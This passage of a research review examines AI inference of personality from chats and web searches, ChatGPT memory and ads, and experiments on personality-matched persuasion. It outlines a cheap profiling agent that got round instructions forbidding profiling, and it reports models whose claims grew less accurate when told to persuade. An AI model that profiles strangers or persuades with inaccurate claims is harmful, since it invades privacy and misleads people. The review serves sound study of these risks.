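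The models predicted cooperation well from students' earlier choices. Given a round in which a student cooperated and one in which a student didn't, they rated cooperation as more likely in the first about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only the conversations, they did so 70% of the time, and adding the conversations to the earlier choices brought no detectable improvement. The models also gave too much weight to promises. Including the current conversation raised their accuracy from 76% to 95% in rounds where students kept their word, but lowered it from 65% to 17% in rounds where students broke it.

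The students cooperated more with an agent whose main trait they shared, by about 4.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of that trait. The models' predictions rose by only 0.8 points, leaving a gap of 3.3. Even when Zhang and colleagues added the students' actual scores from the BFI questionnaire, not estimates, to the prompt, the gap shrank by only about a quarter, to 2.5 points.

These figures are rough. The sample was small, the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the 2.5-point gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers reported how the scores changed this gap, but not whether predictions of individual choices became more accurate.

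Listing in the prompt what a student had said and then done in earlier rounds worked much better than giving their personality scores. When a student announced a choice they hadn't yet made in that game, the models predicted a 69% chance that the student would keep their word, but students did so only 40% of the time. With the list, the prediction fell to 40%. The list showed directly how promises related to choices, whereas the models had to infer what an agreeableness score of 3.8 meant for the next round.

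A personality profile may therefore add little to the forecasts of a company that already knows what its customers have bought, cancelled or promised, especially if a model guessed the profile from text. A profile is likely to be more useful when the company has no such history, as with a new customer.

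## Personality profiles in chatbot memory and automated searches

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has much of the material that a profiler would otherwise have to collect. ChatGPT, for example, keeps notes about its users from one conversation to the next, a feature OpenAI calls memory. Outsiders can also build profiles by having an AI agent search the web for everything about a named person. Researchers have examined both kinds of profile and found many facts, preferences and plans, along with some claims about personality that are much harder to check.

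### What ChatGPT wrote down

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them, or about 32 per person. Each memory is a short note, such as one recording that the user was afraid of failure, particularly in major career decisions.

Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message in which the user seemed to ask for one. The researchers identified these requests by searching for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% unasked. This search can miss requests such as "keep in mind that I'm vegan", and the terms the paper lists are all English, although 30 of the 65 people mainly used another language. Even if the true number of requests were three times as high, ChatGPT would still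 have created 88% of the entries unasked.

The researchers had GPT-4o label the personal data in every entry, using the definitions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It found personal data in 28% of entries, and data that the law protects more strictly, most often about health, in 7%. About 35% of participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not save sensitive details unless the user asked.

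These labels are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. If those entries resembled the rest, answering "no" every time would have matched GPT-4o about 82% of the time. The 28% figure may also be too low under the GDPR, which covers any information about an identifiable person, because every entry belongs to somebody's account.

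The labels for psychological content were more reliable, with 93% agreement. GPT-4o checked for seven kinds of mental state and found at least one in 52% of entries. The table shows how common each kind was among those entries. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an entry can contain several kinds.

| Mental state | Example of what ChatGPT recorded | Share of psychological entries |
|---|---|---|
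| Desire | Wants to make meaningful changes in his life | 73% |
| Intention | Wants to focus on improving self-regulation | 16% |
| Emotion | Sometimes feels lonely despite having friends and family | 14% |
| Belief | Relies on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach | 11% |
| Perception | Finds that marijuana helps them slow down | 7% |
| Knowledge | Did not know what a Gantt chart was | 7% |
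| Non-literal meaning | Compares their hair to a basket of bananas | 2% |

Most of the entries in the 52% record desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences, so the figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT had assessed its users' personalities. Only about 7% of all entries record an emotion. Dash and colleagues compare the notes to what psychologists call characteristic adaptations, which are goals and plans that last longer than a mood but are more specific than a trait. They didn't estimate anyone's Big Five scores. Still, memory could make personality inference easier by gathering revealing remarks in one place, such as the one about fear of failure.

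Most entries stayed close to what the user had written. GPT-4o rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For instance, someone asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. (GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded, so some of the unsupported entries may be correct.)

The paper's more prominent figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in the user's words, is weaker evidence. It is the average share of an entry's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, and a long history contains most common words. The history also included earlier memories, so a mistaken entry could count as support for a later one.

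### A running summary that users can correct

OpenAI began to replace this list in June 2026. Its announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that combines information from many conversations and keeps it up to date, so that a trip to Singapore planned for July is remembered as a past trip once the month is over. Depending on plan and region, memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. The percentages from the donated histories therefore describe an older system, which some users can still switch back to. The new one may rely more on inference, since it combines conversations instead of noting single remarks.

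OpenAI argues that memory saves people from repeating themselves. In one of its examples, a diver asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". With memory, ChatGPT recommends a flash trigger that fits the diver's camera and housing, instead of the general shopping list it produces without memory.

That answer requires only a record of someone's equipment, but such records are hard to separate from information about character. In another of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT plans a trip for someone who prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. That preference is useful for choosing a restaurant, but it could also be an item on an extraversion questionnaire.

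Users can turn memory off, read and correct a summary of it, or hold a temporary chat that adds nothing to it. These controls are real, but they have gaps that a user could easily overlook:

- The summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, and the sources listed below an answer may not include everything that shaped it.
- "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often, but doesn't delete the chat it came from.
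- To remove a detail completely, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any file that contains it, and disconnect any app that does.

Deleting a conclusion is also less permanent than deleting a fact. If ChatGPT has noted that a user is anxious about work, and the user deletes the note but keeps the chats, a model that reads those chats can infer the anxiety again.

It isn't clear how many people use these controls. In the donated histories, 25 people made at least one detected request to save, change or forget a memory, but others may have used the settings menu. Dash and colleagues suggest keeping personal details out of memory with a tool that rewrites messages before the user sends them. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on 36 messages, the researchers judged that about nine in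 ten rewritten versions still produced a useful answer. But ChatGPT then can't take the person's situation into account in later conversations, which is the purpose of memory.

### Which conclusions people accept

A user who reads every saved memory still doesn't know what a model could conclude from them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) therefore built a tool that draws such conclusions from a person's exported ChatGPT history and shows the messages each one is based on. In their example, a user with a fever asks for help with a sick-leave note to her manager and offers to finish some client work that evening. The tool concludes that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

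Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States rated 215 conclusions about themselves. Each participant chose about half of theirs, and the tool added the ones it had scored as most sensitive. Participants were more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the conclusions accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. (As in Matšenas and colleagues' study, people's own ratings are only weak evidence of accuracy.)

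But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. They were least comfortable with conclusions that were both intrusive and surprising, with an average comfort of 1.7, compared with 4.8 for conclusions that were neither. Some of the unwelcome conclusions were wrong, as when the tool inferred a habit from a single request. Others were right. One participant was uneasy about a conclusion that connected legal records with gender identity, given the political climate.

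Comfort also depended on who would use the conclusion. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

| Conclusion about | The chatbot company, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to show relevant ads | Outside tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Conclusions about psychological traits fell in between, with no consistent pattern. This is a little surprising, but conclusions about their traits may bother people less than the details of a quarrel with a partner.

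Participants wanted to correct false conclusions, keep some accurate ones from leaving the platform, and let others expire when the task was over. One wanted ChatGPT always to ask before sharing anything with a third party. Turning memory off is a crude substitute for these controls because it also removes conclusions that people find useful, which participants were generally more comfortable with.

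These results are a first indication and may not represent public opinion, because the study had few participants and they knew AI well. The conclusions also came from research software, so OpenAI may not draw or store the same ones.

### Choosing advertisements from chats

The gap between the company and advertisers matters because ChatGPT now carries ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test began in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August, the company had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The ads appear below answers for adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan.

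OpenAI matches ads to the current conversation, so someone researching recipes might see an ad for meal kits. If the user has personalised ads switched on, it can also use past chats, memories and earlier reactions to ads. Users get a choice before personalisation begins, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Those who decline still see ads based on the current topic and basic details such as general location. Personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

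OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive chats, memories or names, only totals such as views and clicks. It also promises that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers or appear near conversations about health or politics. The company describes matching ads to topics and past chats, and doesn't mention scoring users' personalities.

However, an advertiser can benefit from a profile without seeing it, because OpenAI chooses which ads each user sees, partly by their expected outcomes. Software that predicts who will respond to an ad could learn that people who write in a worried tone respond to certain offers, even if it wasn't designed to measure neuroticism. It is unknown whether this happens in ChatGPT. Researchers could test this by giving accounts anxious or calm chat histories on the same topics and comparing the ads they receive.

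Monteiro and colleagues asked about advertisers using the conclusions and about the platform using them to improve conversations. OpenAI's arrangement has elements of both, since the platform uses the data on the advertiser's behalf. People who accept memory for better answers may not accept it for better ads.

### Profiles built from a name and an employer

Even someone who has never used a chatbot may have left enough traces online for a profile. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts with a person's full name and main affiliation, such as a university. It works in up to five rounds:

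1. A language model writes search queries based on what the profile already contains.
2. It scores the results for relevance, novelty and likely value, and the agent opens the promising pages.
3. It checks that each page is about the right person, then adds, updates or deletes facts. A second model examines any photographs.
4. It looks for conclusions that follow only from combining several sources, and for gaps to fill in the next round.

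The researchers tested the agent on 30 consenting computer scientists, and people checked every statement. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, an average profile had 96 statements, of which 93% were correct. The other seven or so were not marked as false. Three doctoral students who did the same task by hand found an average of 15 facts in 18 minutes, all correct.

The paper's summary reports over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, but no single result in this test supports all three figures. The cost is for Gemini, which took about 21 minutes per person. GPT-4o took about five minutes and was 92% accurate, but it refused in 30% of cases. The method is still fast and inexpensive. It also worked on 30 volunteers with more varied occupations, who confirmed 92% of the statements about them, which averaged 68 per person.

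The overall accuracy hides large differences between kinds of statement, as the results for the computer scientists show.

| Statement about | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects, publications and awards | 99% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Family, friends and colleagues | 98% | 98% | 84% | 93% |
| Education | 85% | 84% | 91% | 78% |
| Current and past locations | 83% | 80% | 95% | 83% |
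| Personality, values and beliefs | 98% | 100% | 21% | 40% |

Statements about personality, values and beliefs had an average accuracy of 52%, the lowest of all 17 categories. These statements are mostly guesses, whereas anyone can look up awards and degrees.

GPT-4o's perfect score doesn't contradict this, because GPT-4o may have made only the few such statements that had clear support. The published percentages fit a total of 11 from GPT-4o, compared with 92 from GPT-4.1. The researchers also didn't give anyone a personality questionnaire, so a checker can only judge whether "curious" seems to fit the evidence, not confirm it as they could confirm that someone won an award.

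Besides finding simple facts and guessing at character, an agent can draw conclusions by combining posts. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work, from another city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both. The agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a likely level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was shocked, because no single post had revealed it.

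People regard personality as private. In a separate survey of 60 people, Chen and colleagues asked how sensitive various kinds of information would be if a stranger had them. Personality, values and beliefs scored 5.8 out of 7, below health and finances at 7.0 but well above accomplishments at 3.1.

Profiles also made recommendations more appealing. A model used each volunteer's profile to suggest jobs, products and titles for online posts, and the volunteers chose between these and other suggestions without knowing which were which. Volunteers preferred suggestions based on the full profile 87% to 90% of the time over those based on no information, and 70% to 80% of the time over those based on an ordinary AI search with reasoning. These results don't isolate the effect of personality, because knowing a person's career would also improve job recommendations.

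A stranger may not need a special agent to profile someone. The researchers gave the AI assistants on 11 platforms a set of usernames and asked for profiles of the users. The assistants from Google, Microsoft, X, TikTok and four other companies answered directly, while Reddit's and WeChat's refused. Instructions forbidding profiling did little to stop the researchers' own agent, probably because each step, such as summarising a web page, looks harmless by itself.

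### Evidence of misuse

There is far more evidence that these profiles are possible than that anyone has misused them. Chen and colleagues analysed 2,159 comments on a post by a Chinese social media user who had found that searching WeChat for a name and a region could turn up university publicity with a student's photograph, course and class. Commenters mentioned harassment, anxiety and losses. Nobody verified these reports, and a distressing post attracts people with similar experiences. The complaints were also mainly about exposed facts rather than inferred personality traits.

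The researchers cite news reports of another incident in China, in which an AI application allegedly revealed a person's social media ID when given their name and university, although the person had deleted the original post. Similar searches sometimes returned phone numbers. If the reports are accurate, this is a serious privacy failure, but again it didn't involve judging anyone's personality.

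Dash and colleagues found health details in ChatGPT's memory that OpenAI's policy should mostly have kept out, but they don't report that anyone exploited them. Chen and colleagues and Monteiro and colleagues also don't document a case in which someone used an inferred trait to defraud, manipulate or reject a person. The lack of documented cases is only weakly reassuring, because the victim of a tailored message rarely learns how the sender chose the words, and a rejected job applicant seldom sees the score. A fraudster may not need to guess the recipient's personality, since a message that mentions the right employer, conference and co-author can be convincing without it.

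## Whether messages fitted to personality persuade more

Personality matching means fitting a message, or a chatbot's manner, to the recipient's personality traits. Some researchers report that it makes a model's messages clearly more persuasive, and others that it adds almost nothing. Much of the disagreement arises because they compare matched messages with different alternatives.

### Choosing the right comparison

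Suppose a phone company has equal numbers of extraverted and introverted customers, and four advertisements. One shows a party and another shows a quiet evening at home. The third is an ordinary ad that someone wrote in ten minutes. The fourth, about battery life, beat twenty other ads in a trial. The table gives invented sales per 1,000 people who see each ad.

| Advertisement | Extraverts | Introverts |
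|---|---|---|
| Party | 12 | 6 |
| Quiet evening | 6 | 12 |
| Ordinary ad | 10 | 10 |
| Battery life | 13 | 13 |

If the company shows the party ad to extraverts and the quiet evening ad to introverts, it makes 12 sales per 1,000. Swapping the two ads would cut that to 6, so a researcher could truthfully report that matching doubles sales. Matching also produces 20% more sales than the ordinary ad. But the company would sell even more by showing everyone the ad about battery life.

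Matched ads have an advantage over mismatched ones partly because a mismatched ad can put people off. An advertiser who has to guess people's traits will often send mismatched ads by accident. Zero-shot estimates from Facebook posts place about 59% of people in the correct half of a trait. Suppose a company makes 12 sales per 1,000 customers with matched ads, 6 with mismatched ads and 10 with an ordinary ad. At 59% accuracy, it would make 0.59 × 12 + 0.41 × 6 = 9.5 sales per 1,000, fewer than with the ordinary ad. Matching would beat the ordinary ad only if the company guessed correctly for more than two-thirds of its customers.

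### Facebook advertisements and Cambridge Analytica

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz and colleagues, reports on ads shown to more than 3.5 million Facebook users. The researchers aimed each ad at users who had liked pages popular with extraverts or introverts, or with people high or low in openness, without having personality test scores for the users themselves. Ads that matched the audience brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

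Because Matz and colleagues inferred people's traits and counted actual purchases, their experiments came closer to real persuasion than all but a few later ones. But purchases were rare. One campaign, for a beauty retailer, reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, so a 50% advantage would amount to about 80 sales.

Dean Eckles and two other researchers raised a more serious objection in 2018. Facebook's software selects who sees an ad, favouring people who are likely to respond. The two versions of an ad may therefore have reached different kinds of people within the same target group, which could explain some of the difference in sales. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* points out that Matz and colleagues didn't claim that every individual can be targeted successfully.

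The experiments were published shortly before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which was about the same technique. The political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted that it could sway voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations.

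Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) write in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that the company's real effect is difficult to establish and that its early claims were most likely exaggerated. A British parliamentary committee said that targeting which plays on people's fears contributes to a "democratic crisis", but it was judging the practice and did not measure its effect on votes. To measure that effect, someone would have had to withhold the ads from a random group of voters and compare the groups afterwards. The affair is therefore very weak evidence that psychological targeting works, though it is good evidence that campaigns will pay for it.

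### Advertisements written by a model

Before language models, an advertiser who wanted ten versions of an ad had to pay someone to write them. A model can produce them almost for free. Jacob Teeny, a marketing researcher, calls this "the industrialization of influence" in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*

Teeny also worked on the main experiments supporting the idea that models can persuade people better by matching messages to their personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. In the simplest, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants said which ad they found more effective, then took a Big Five test.

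The table shows the results for extraversion, with effects in standard deviations. The last two rows aren't strictly comparable with the others because they come from a design in which each person saw only one ad.

| What people judged | People | Effect of matching (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two iPhone ads side by side | 120 | 0.40 (0.16 to 0.63) |
| The same ads, new participants | 471 | 0.29 (0.18 to 0.39) |
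| Two sneaker ads side by side | 192 | 0.19 (0.01 to 0.37) |
| One iPhone ad: how effective it is | 320 | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.47) |
| One iPhone ad: how much they would pay | 320 | 0.04 (−0.19 to 0.27) |

Matching affected what people thought of an ad more reliably than what they would pay. Matching on openness gave similar results to matching on extraversion in the side-by-side tests, but matching on agreeableness never had a significant effect. Across all the traits, topics and measures in the paper, 30 of 33 effects were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

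The earlier experiments compare one tailored ad with another. The last is more informative because it includes generic ads. Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people who had already taken the personality test. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both fitted to that person's most unusual trait. Participants also rated a generic ad for each product.

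People who saw the personalised Rome ad first were willing to spend $117 more than those who saw the generic one first, on a scale of up to $2,000. That is a difference of 0.24 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.47. Comparing each person's answers to both ads gave a smaller advantage of $58. For the sneakers, the same comparisons gave advantages of $5 and $2, and neither was significant. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more to personalise than a pair of shoes does.

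The Rome result is the best evidence in the paper, but it has two weaknesses. The generic ad came from a one-line prompt, and the researchers picked it at random from five without testing which was best. They also didn't show anyone a Rome ad written for a different personality. The ad for extraverts describes nightlife until sunrise and the one for careless people describes lie-ins and no schedule, while the generic ad lists landmarks and restaurants. The personalised ads may simply be livelier, and so more persuasive to people of any personality.

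These experiments also used questionnaire scores, which an advertiser wouldn't normally have. In one of them, people would pay $33 more for the iPhone in the extraverted ad for each standard deviation of extraversion. If the advertiser had only estimates that correlate at 0.29 with the real scores, each standard deviation of estimated extraversion would add about $10.

### Small effects and large audiences

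Simchon and colleagues tested political messages, using openness as the trait. They took ten real political ads from Facebook and used a language model to estimate how much each would appeal to open people. British participants rated how persuasive they found each ad. The researchers then measured the mismatch between person and ad:

$$\text{mismatch} = |z_{\text{person}} - z_{\text{ad}}|$$

Here $z$ is an openness score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The researchers also had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads for people high and low in openness, then repeated the test.

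| Ads | People | Change in rating for each unit of mismatch (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Real ads | 440 | −0.07 (−0.09 to −0.05) |
| Real ads, repeated | 804 | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.07) |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | 803 | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 804 | −0.03 (−0.04 to −0.02) |

The ratings ran from 1 to 5, so these effects are tiny, and they were smaller for the models' ads than for the real ones. Simchon and colleagues argue that tiny effects matter when the audience is large. When they replaced the typical mismatch with a perfect match in a simulation, 2,490 more people in every 100,000 found the message persuasive, and elections are often decided by smaller margins than that.

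The simulation counts a person as persuaded if their rating of the ad passes the midpoint of the scale, so the figure of 2,490 doesn't measure changed votes. Such ratings do predict attitudes and intentions, with a correlation of 0.41 in a meta-analysis that Simchon and colleagues cite, but many people could admire an ad and still vote as they always have. A perfect match also requires perfect knowledge of everyone's openness. And the simulation doesn't compare matching with finding one better ad and sending it to all 100,000 people.

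The effect seems to persist even when people are told about the matching. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities, and this did not detectably change the effect of matching. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports the same for ads matched on openness.

### Political messages against a generic one

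*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared fitted messages with a generic one, which most of these experiments don't do. The 8,587 participants first gave details such as age, education, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Some people received a message fitted to their own details, some received one fitted to false details, and others received a message called the "best message", which GPT-4 wrote without any information about the reader. The table shows how far each kind moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

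| Issue | Fitted to the reader | Fitted to false details | Written for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The results for the NATO messages were much like those for the imaginary phone ads. The message written for everyone was more persuasive than both the correctly fitted message and the wrongly fitted one. The correctly fitted message was almost six times as persuasive as the wrongly fitted one, so a researcher who tested only those two would have concluded that microtargeting was very effective.

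On average, fitted messages weren't significantly more or less persuasive than generic ones (P = 0.23). That P-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better for the fitted messages, so any benefit is modest at most. GPT-4's messages were also no more persuasive when based on nine details about the reader than when based on one.

According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Teeny and Matz replied that fitting a message to someone's demographics shouldn't work if those demographics matter little to that person, and that fitting it to personality or moral values is more promising. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their own experiment was not conclusive and said they expect others to find benefits from personalisation. They had already suggested that GPT-4 might represent each demographic group crudely, in which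 case its messages would appeal to a stereotype instead of the reader.

Other results on political messages are mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial American issues. But Hackenburg and Margetts describe earlier research by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which targeting had a significant advantage over untargeted strategies on some issues. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, while falsely personalised appeals did worst in both.

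### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A model can't respond to the reader's objections in a single message, so personalisation might matter more in conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

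The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They put the person's starting opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such information, and used a second model to choose replies likely to persuade that person. The table compares the average benefit of personalisation with that of other changes.

| Change | Gain in percentage points (95% interval, where published) |
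|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Talking with GPT-4o instead of reading its message | 2.94 |
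| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Personalisation had a real effect, but no version of it added more than one point. The average conversation in the study moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personalisation contributed less than a twentieth of that. Each additional factual claim that a model made went with a gain of about 0.30 points, which means that knowing the user was worth roughly one and a half more claims. (The claims didn't have to be true. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.)

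This is the strongest evidence against the idea that personal data is what makes AI persuasive, because the sample was very large and the study compared the same models with and without the data. It isn't conclusive, though. None of the three methods used Big Five scores, and the baseline already included some personalisation, because a chatbot learns about the user as they talk and can adapt its arguments even without a profile. A persuader can also use both facts and profiles, and a gain of half a point is worth having when it takes almost no extra effort.

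People often cite Francesco Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) as evidence that tailored messages do persuade more. In their experiment, 900 people held short online debates with either a person or GPT-4, and some of the opponents received information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, its odds of increasing the participant's agreement were 81% higher than a human opponent's (confidence interval 26% to 161%).

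The information was demographic, such as age, education and political affiliation, so the experiment didn't test whether fitting messages to personality makes them more persuasive. The 81% also combines the effect of debating GPT-4 rather than a human with the effect of the opponent having the information. GPT-4's advantage without the information wasn't significant, which suggests that the information helped, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't establish a difference between the groups. That requires comparing GPT-4 with the information directly to GPT-4 without it, and 900 people spread over 12 conditions are too few to measure the difference precisely. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) compares the result with larger studies in which microtargeting added little to a strong generic prompt.

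### Messages that suit the topic

One reason for the weak results may be that a model asked to write for a certain personality says too little about the product. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, noticed this when GPT-4 wrote ads for a smartwatch. The version for conventional people mentioned health data, calls and payments, while the version for open people called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about what it does.

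Xu and colleagues first tested ads like these and similar messages about flu vaccination on 189 Chinese participants, and matching worked for only one of four combinations of trait and topic. They then told GPT-4 which features both versions of a message had to mention. With 219 new participants, nearly all the comparisons showed a matching effect, of 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations. In a third experiment, with 210 people and five other topics, 16 of 18 comparisons showed one. A message that talks about the reader has less space for the argument, which may also help to explain why GPT-4's fitted messages about China did so much worse than its generic ones.

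The third experiment also showed that matching can select the wrong message, because some versions were more popular with everybody. Participants preferred the sociable version of an ad for a music festival by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations. Extraverts and introverts differed by at most 0.68 in any comparison in the experiment, so the introverted half must still have preferred the sociable version on average. An advertiser who sent introverts the quieter version would have sent most of them the one they liked less. The warm, agreeable version of an appeal for disaster relief was also more popular with everyone.

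Matching ads to personality could be worthwhile for bottled water, where neither version was preferred overall. But Xu and colleagues only asked people to choose between two tailored versions, so it is unknown whether an untailored ad about clean water would have beaten both. Their participants were also young, and nearly all had degrees.

### A chatbot that resembles the user

Companies can match a chatbot's manner to the user, as well as its message, and people seem to like this. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026), 100 people took a Big Five test and then chatted with two versions of GPT-4.1, one given their own profile and the other the exact opposite. Participants felt closer to the version that resembled them, by 0.57 standard deviations (0.36 to 0.78), and 64% preferred it.

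This experiment also compared a match with a mismatch, and the mismatched chatbot was probably unpleasant to talk to. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable and calm, so a chatbot with the opposite personality is disagreeable and anxious. The opposite version sent more negative messages, and the preference for a similar chatbot was strongest among agreeable people. In an earlier experiment by the same team, participants generally preferred a chatbot without anxiety to an anxious one, although anxious people felt closer to the anxious one than other participants did. A neutral, friendly chatbot might have done better than both versions in the main experiment.

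Liking a chatbot is also different from doing what it suggests. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people discuss a charity with one of eight chatbots that differed in optimism, authority and use of emotion. The chatbot's overall personality had no significant effect on donations. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent, yet tended to give more after talking to them. The researchers didn't match the personalities to the users, but the result is a good reason not to measure a chatbot's influence by its ratings.

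Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, varied how a chatbot argued while keeping its recommendation and evidence the same. Their 240 participants ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with the chatbot, which argued for a particular ranking, and then ranked them again. The chatbot matched its style to the personality of half the participants. Independently of this, it framed its arguments around the demographics and values of half the participants.

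Participants noticed both kinds of personalisation, but only the second reliably changed what they did. It raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59%, and it roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the chatbot's choice (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Yet these participants didn't rate the chatbot as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, so a company that monitored only user satisfaction would miss the influence.

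Personalisation clearly outperformed a generic chatbot here, in sharp contrast to the results on politics. Someone's values and circumstances are directly relevant to whether they should accept a risky investment, but may have little to do with the case for sanctions on China. The stocks were also deliberately hard to choose between, so a small influence could change how people ranked them. With 240 people, the test of matching the chatbot's style can rule out a large effect but not a small one. Rahman and colleagues cite a similar result from Ruijten, who found that matching a system's style to the user made people like it more but didn't make it more persuasive.

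Most of these conversations lasted minutes, and a companion that someone talks to every day could have more influence. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), 90 people rated health messages, some of which were fitted to their Big Five traits. Their ratings were more closely related to how many fitted messages they had seen overall than to whether a particular message was fitted, which would make sense if the effect builds up. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier study in which personalisation led people to see an AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, without affecting their social or emotional health. Neither result is about persuasion, and testing whether a familiar, well-matched chatbot is more persuasive after six months would require an experiment of that length.

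### A test of the whole chain

Each experiment so far covers part of what a manipulator would do. In 2017, Matz and colleagues inferred traits and counted purchases, but people wrote the ads and Facebook chose the audience. In the later experiments, models wrote the messages, but the researchers already had personality scores from questionnaires and mostly asked people what they thought of the ads. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, but they didn't fit the conversations to personality.

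A complete test would begin with text that volunteers had written for other purposes, such as old posts or chat histories. A model would estimate their traits from it, and the researchers would assign each person at random to receive one of four messages:

- the best generic message, which had already beaten many others in a trial with different people
- a message fitted to the traits that the model inferred
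- a message fitted to the person's own questionnaire scores
- a message fitted to the inferred traits of another, randomly chosen participant

The fitted messages should go through as many drafts and trials as the generic one, or the comparison would favor the generic one. Every version should also contain the same facts, as in Xu and colleagues' later experiments. The researchers would then measure something that requires the participant to spend money or effort, and measure it again after a month.

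The message fitted to a stranger would show whether tailored writing is simply livelier. If it worked as well as the one fitted to the reader, personality wouldn't explain why either worked. We could also learn from the message based on questionnaire scores how much less persuasive a message is when the persuader has to guess the reader's personality. If even that message persuaded no better than the best generic one, inferring personality more accurately wouldn't make matching any more dangerous.

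Such a test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two groups, researchers need about

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

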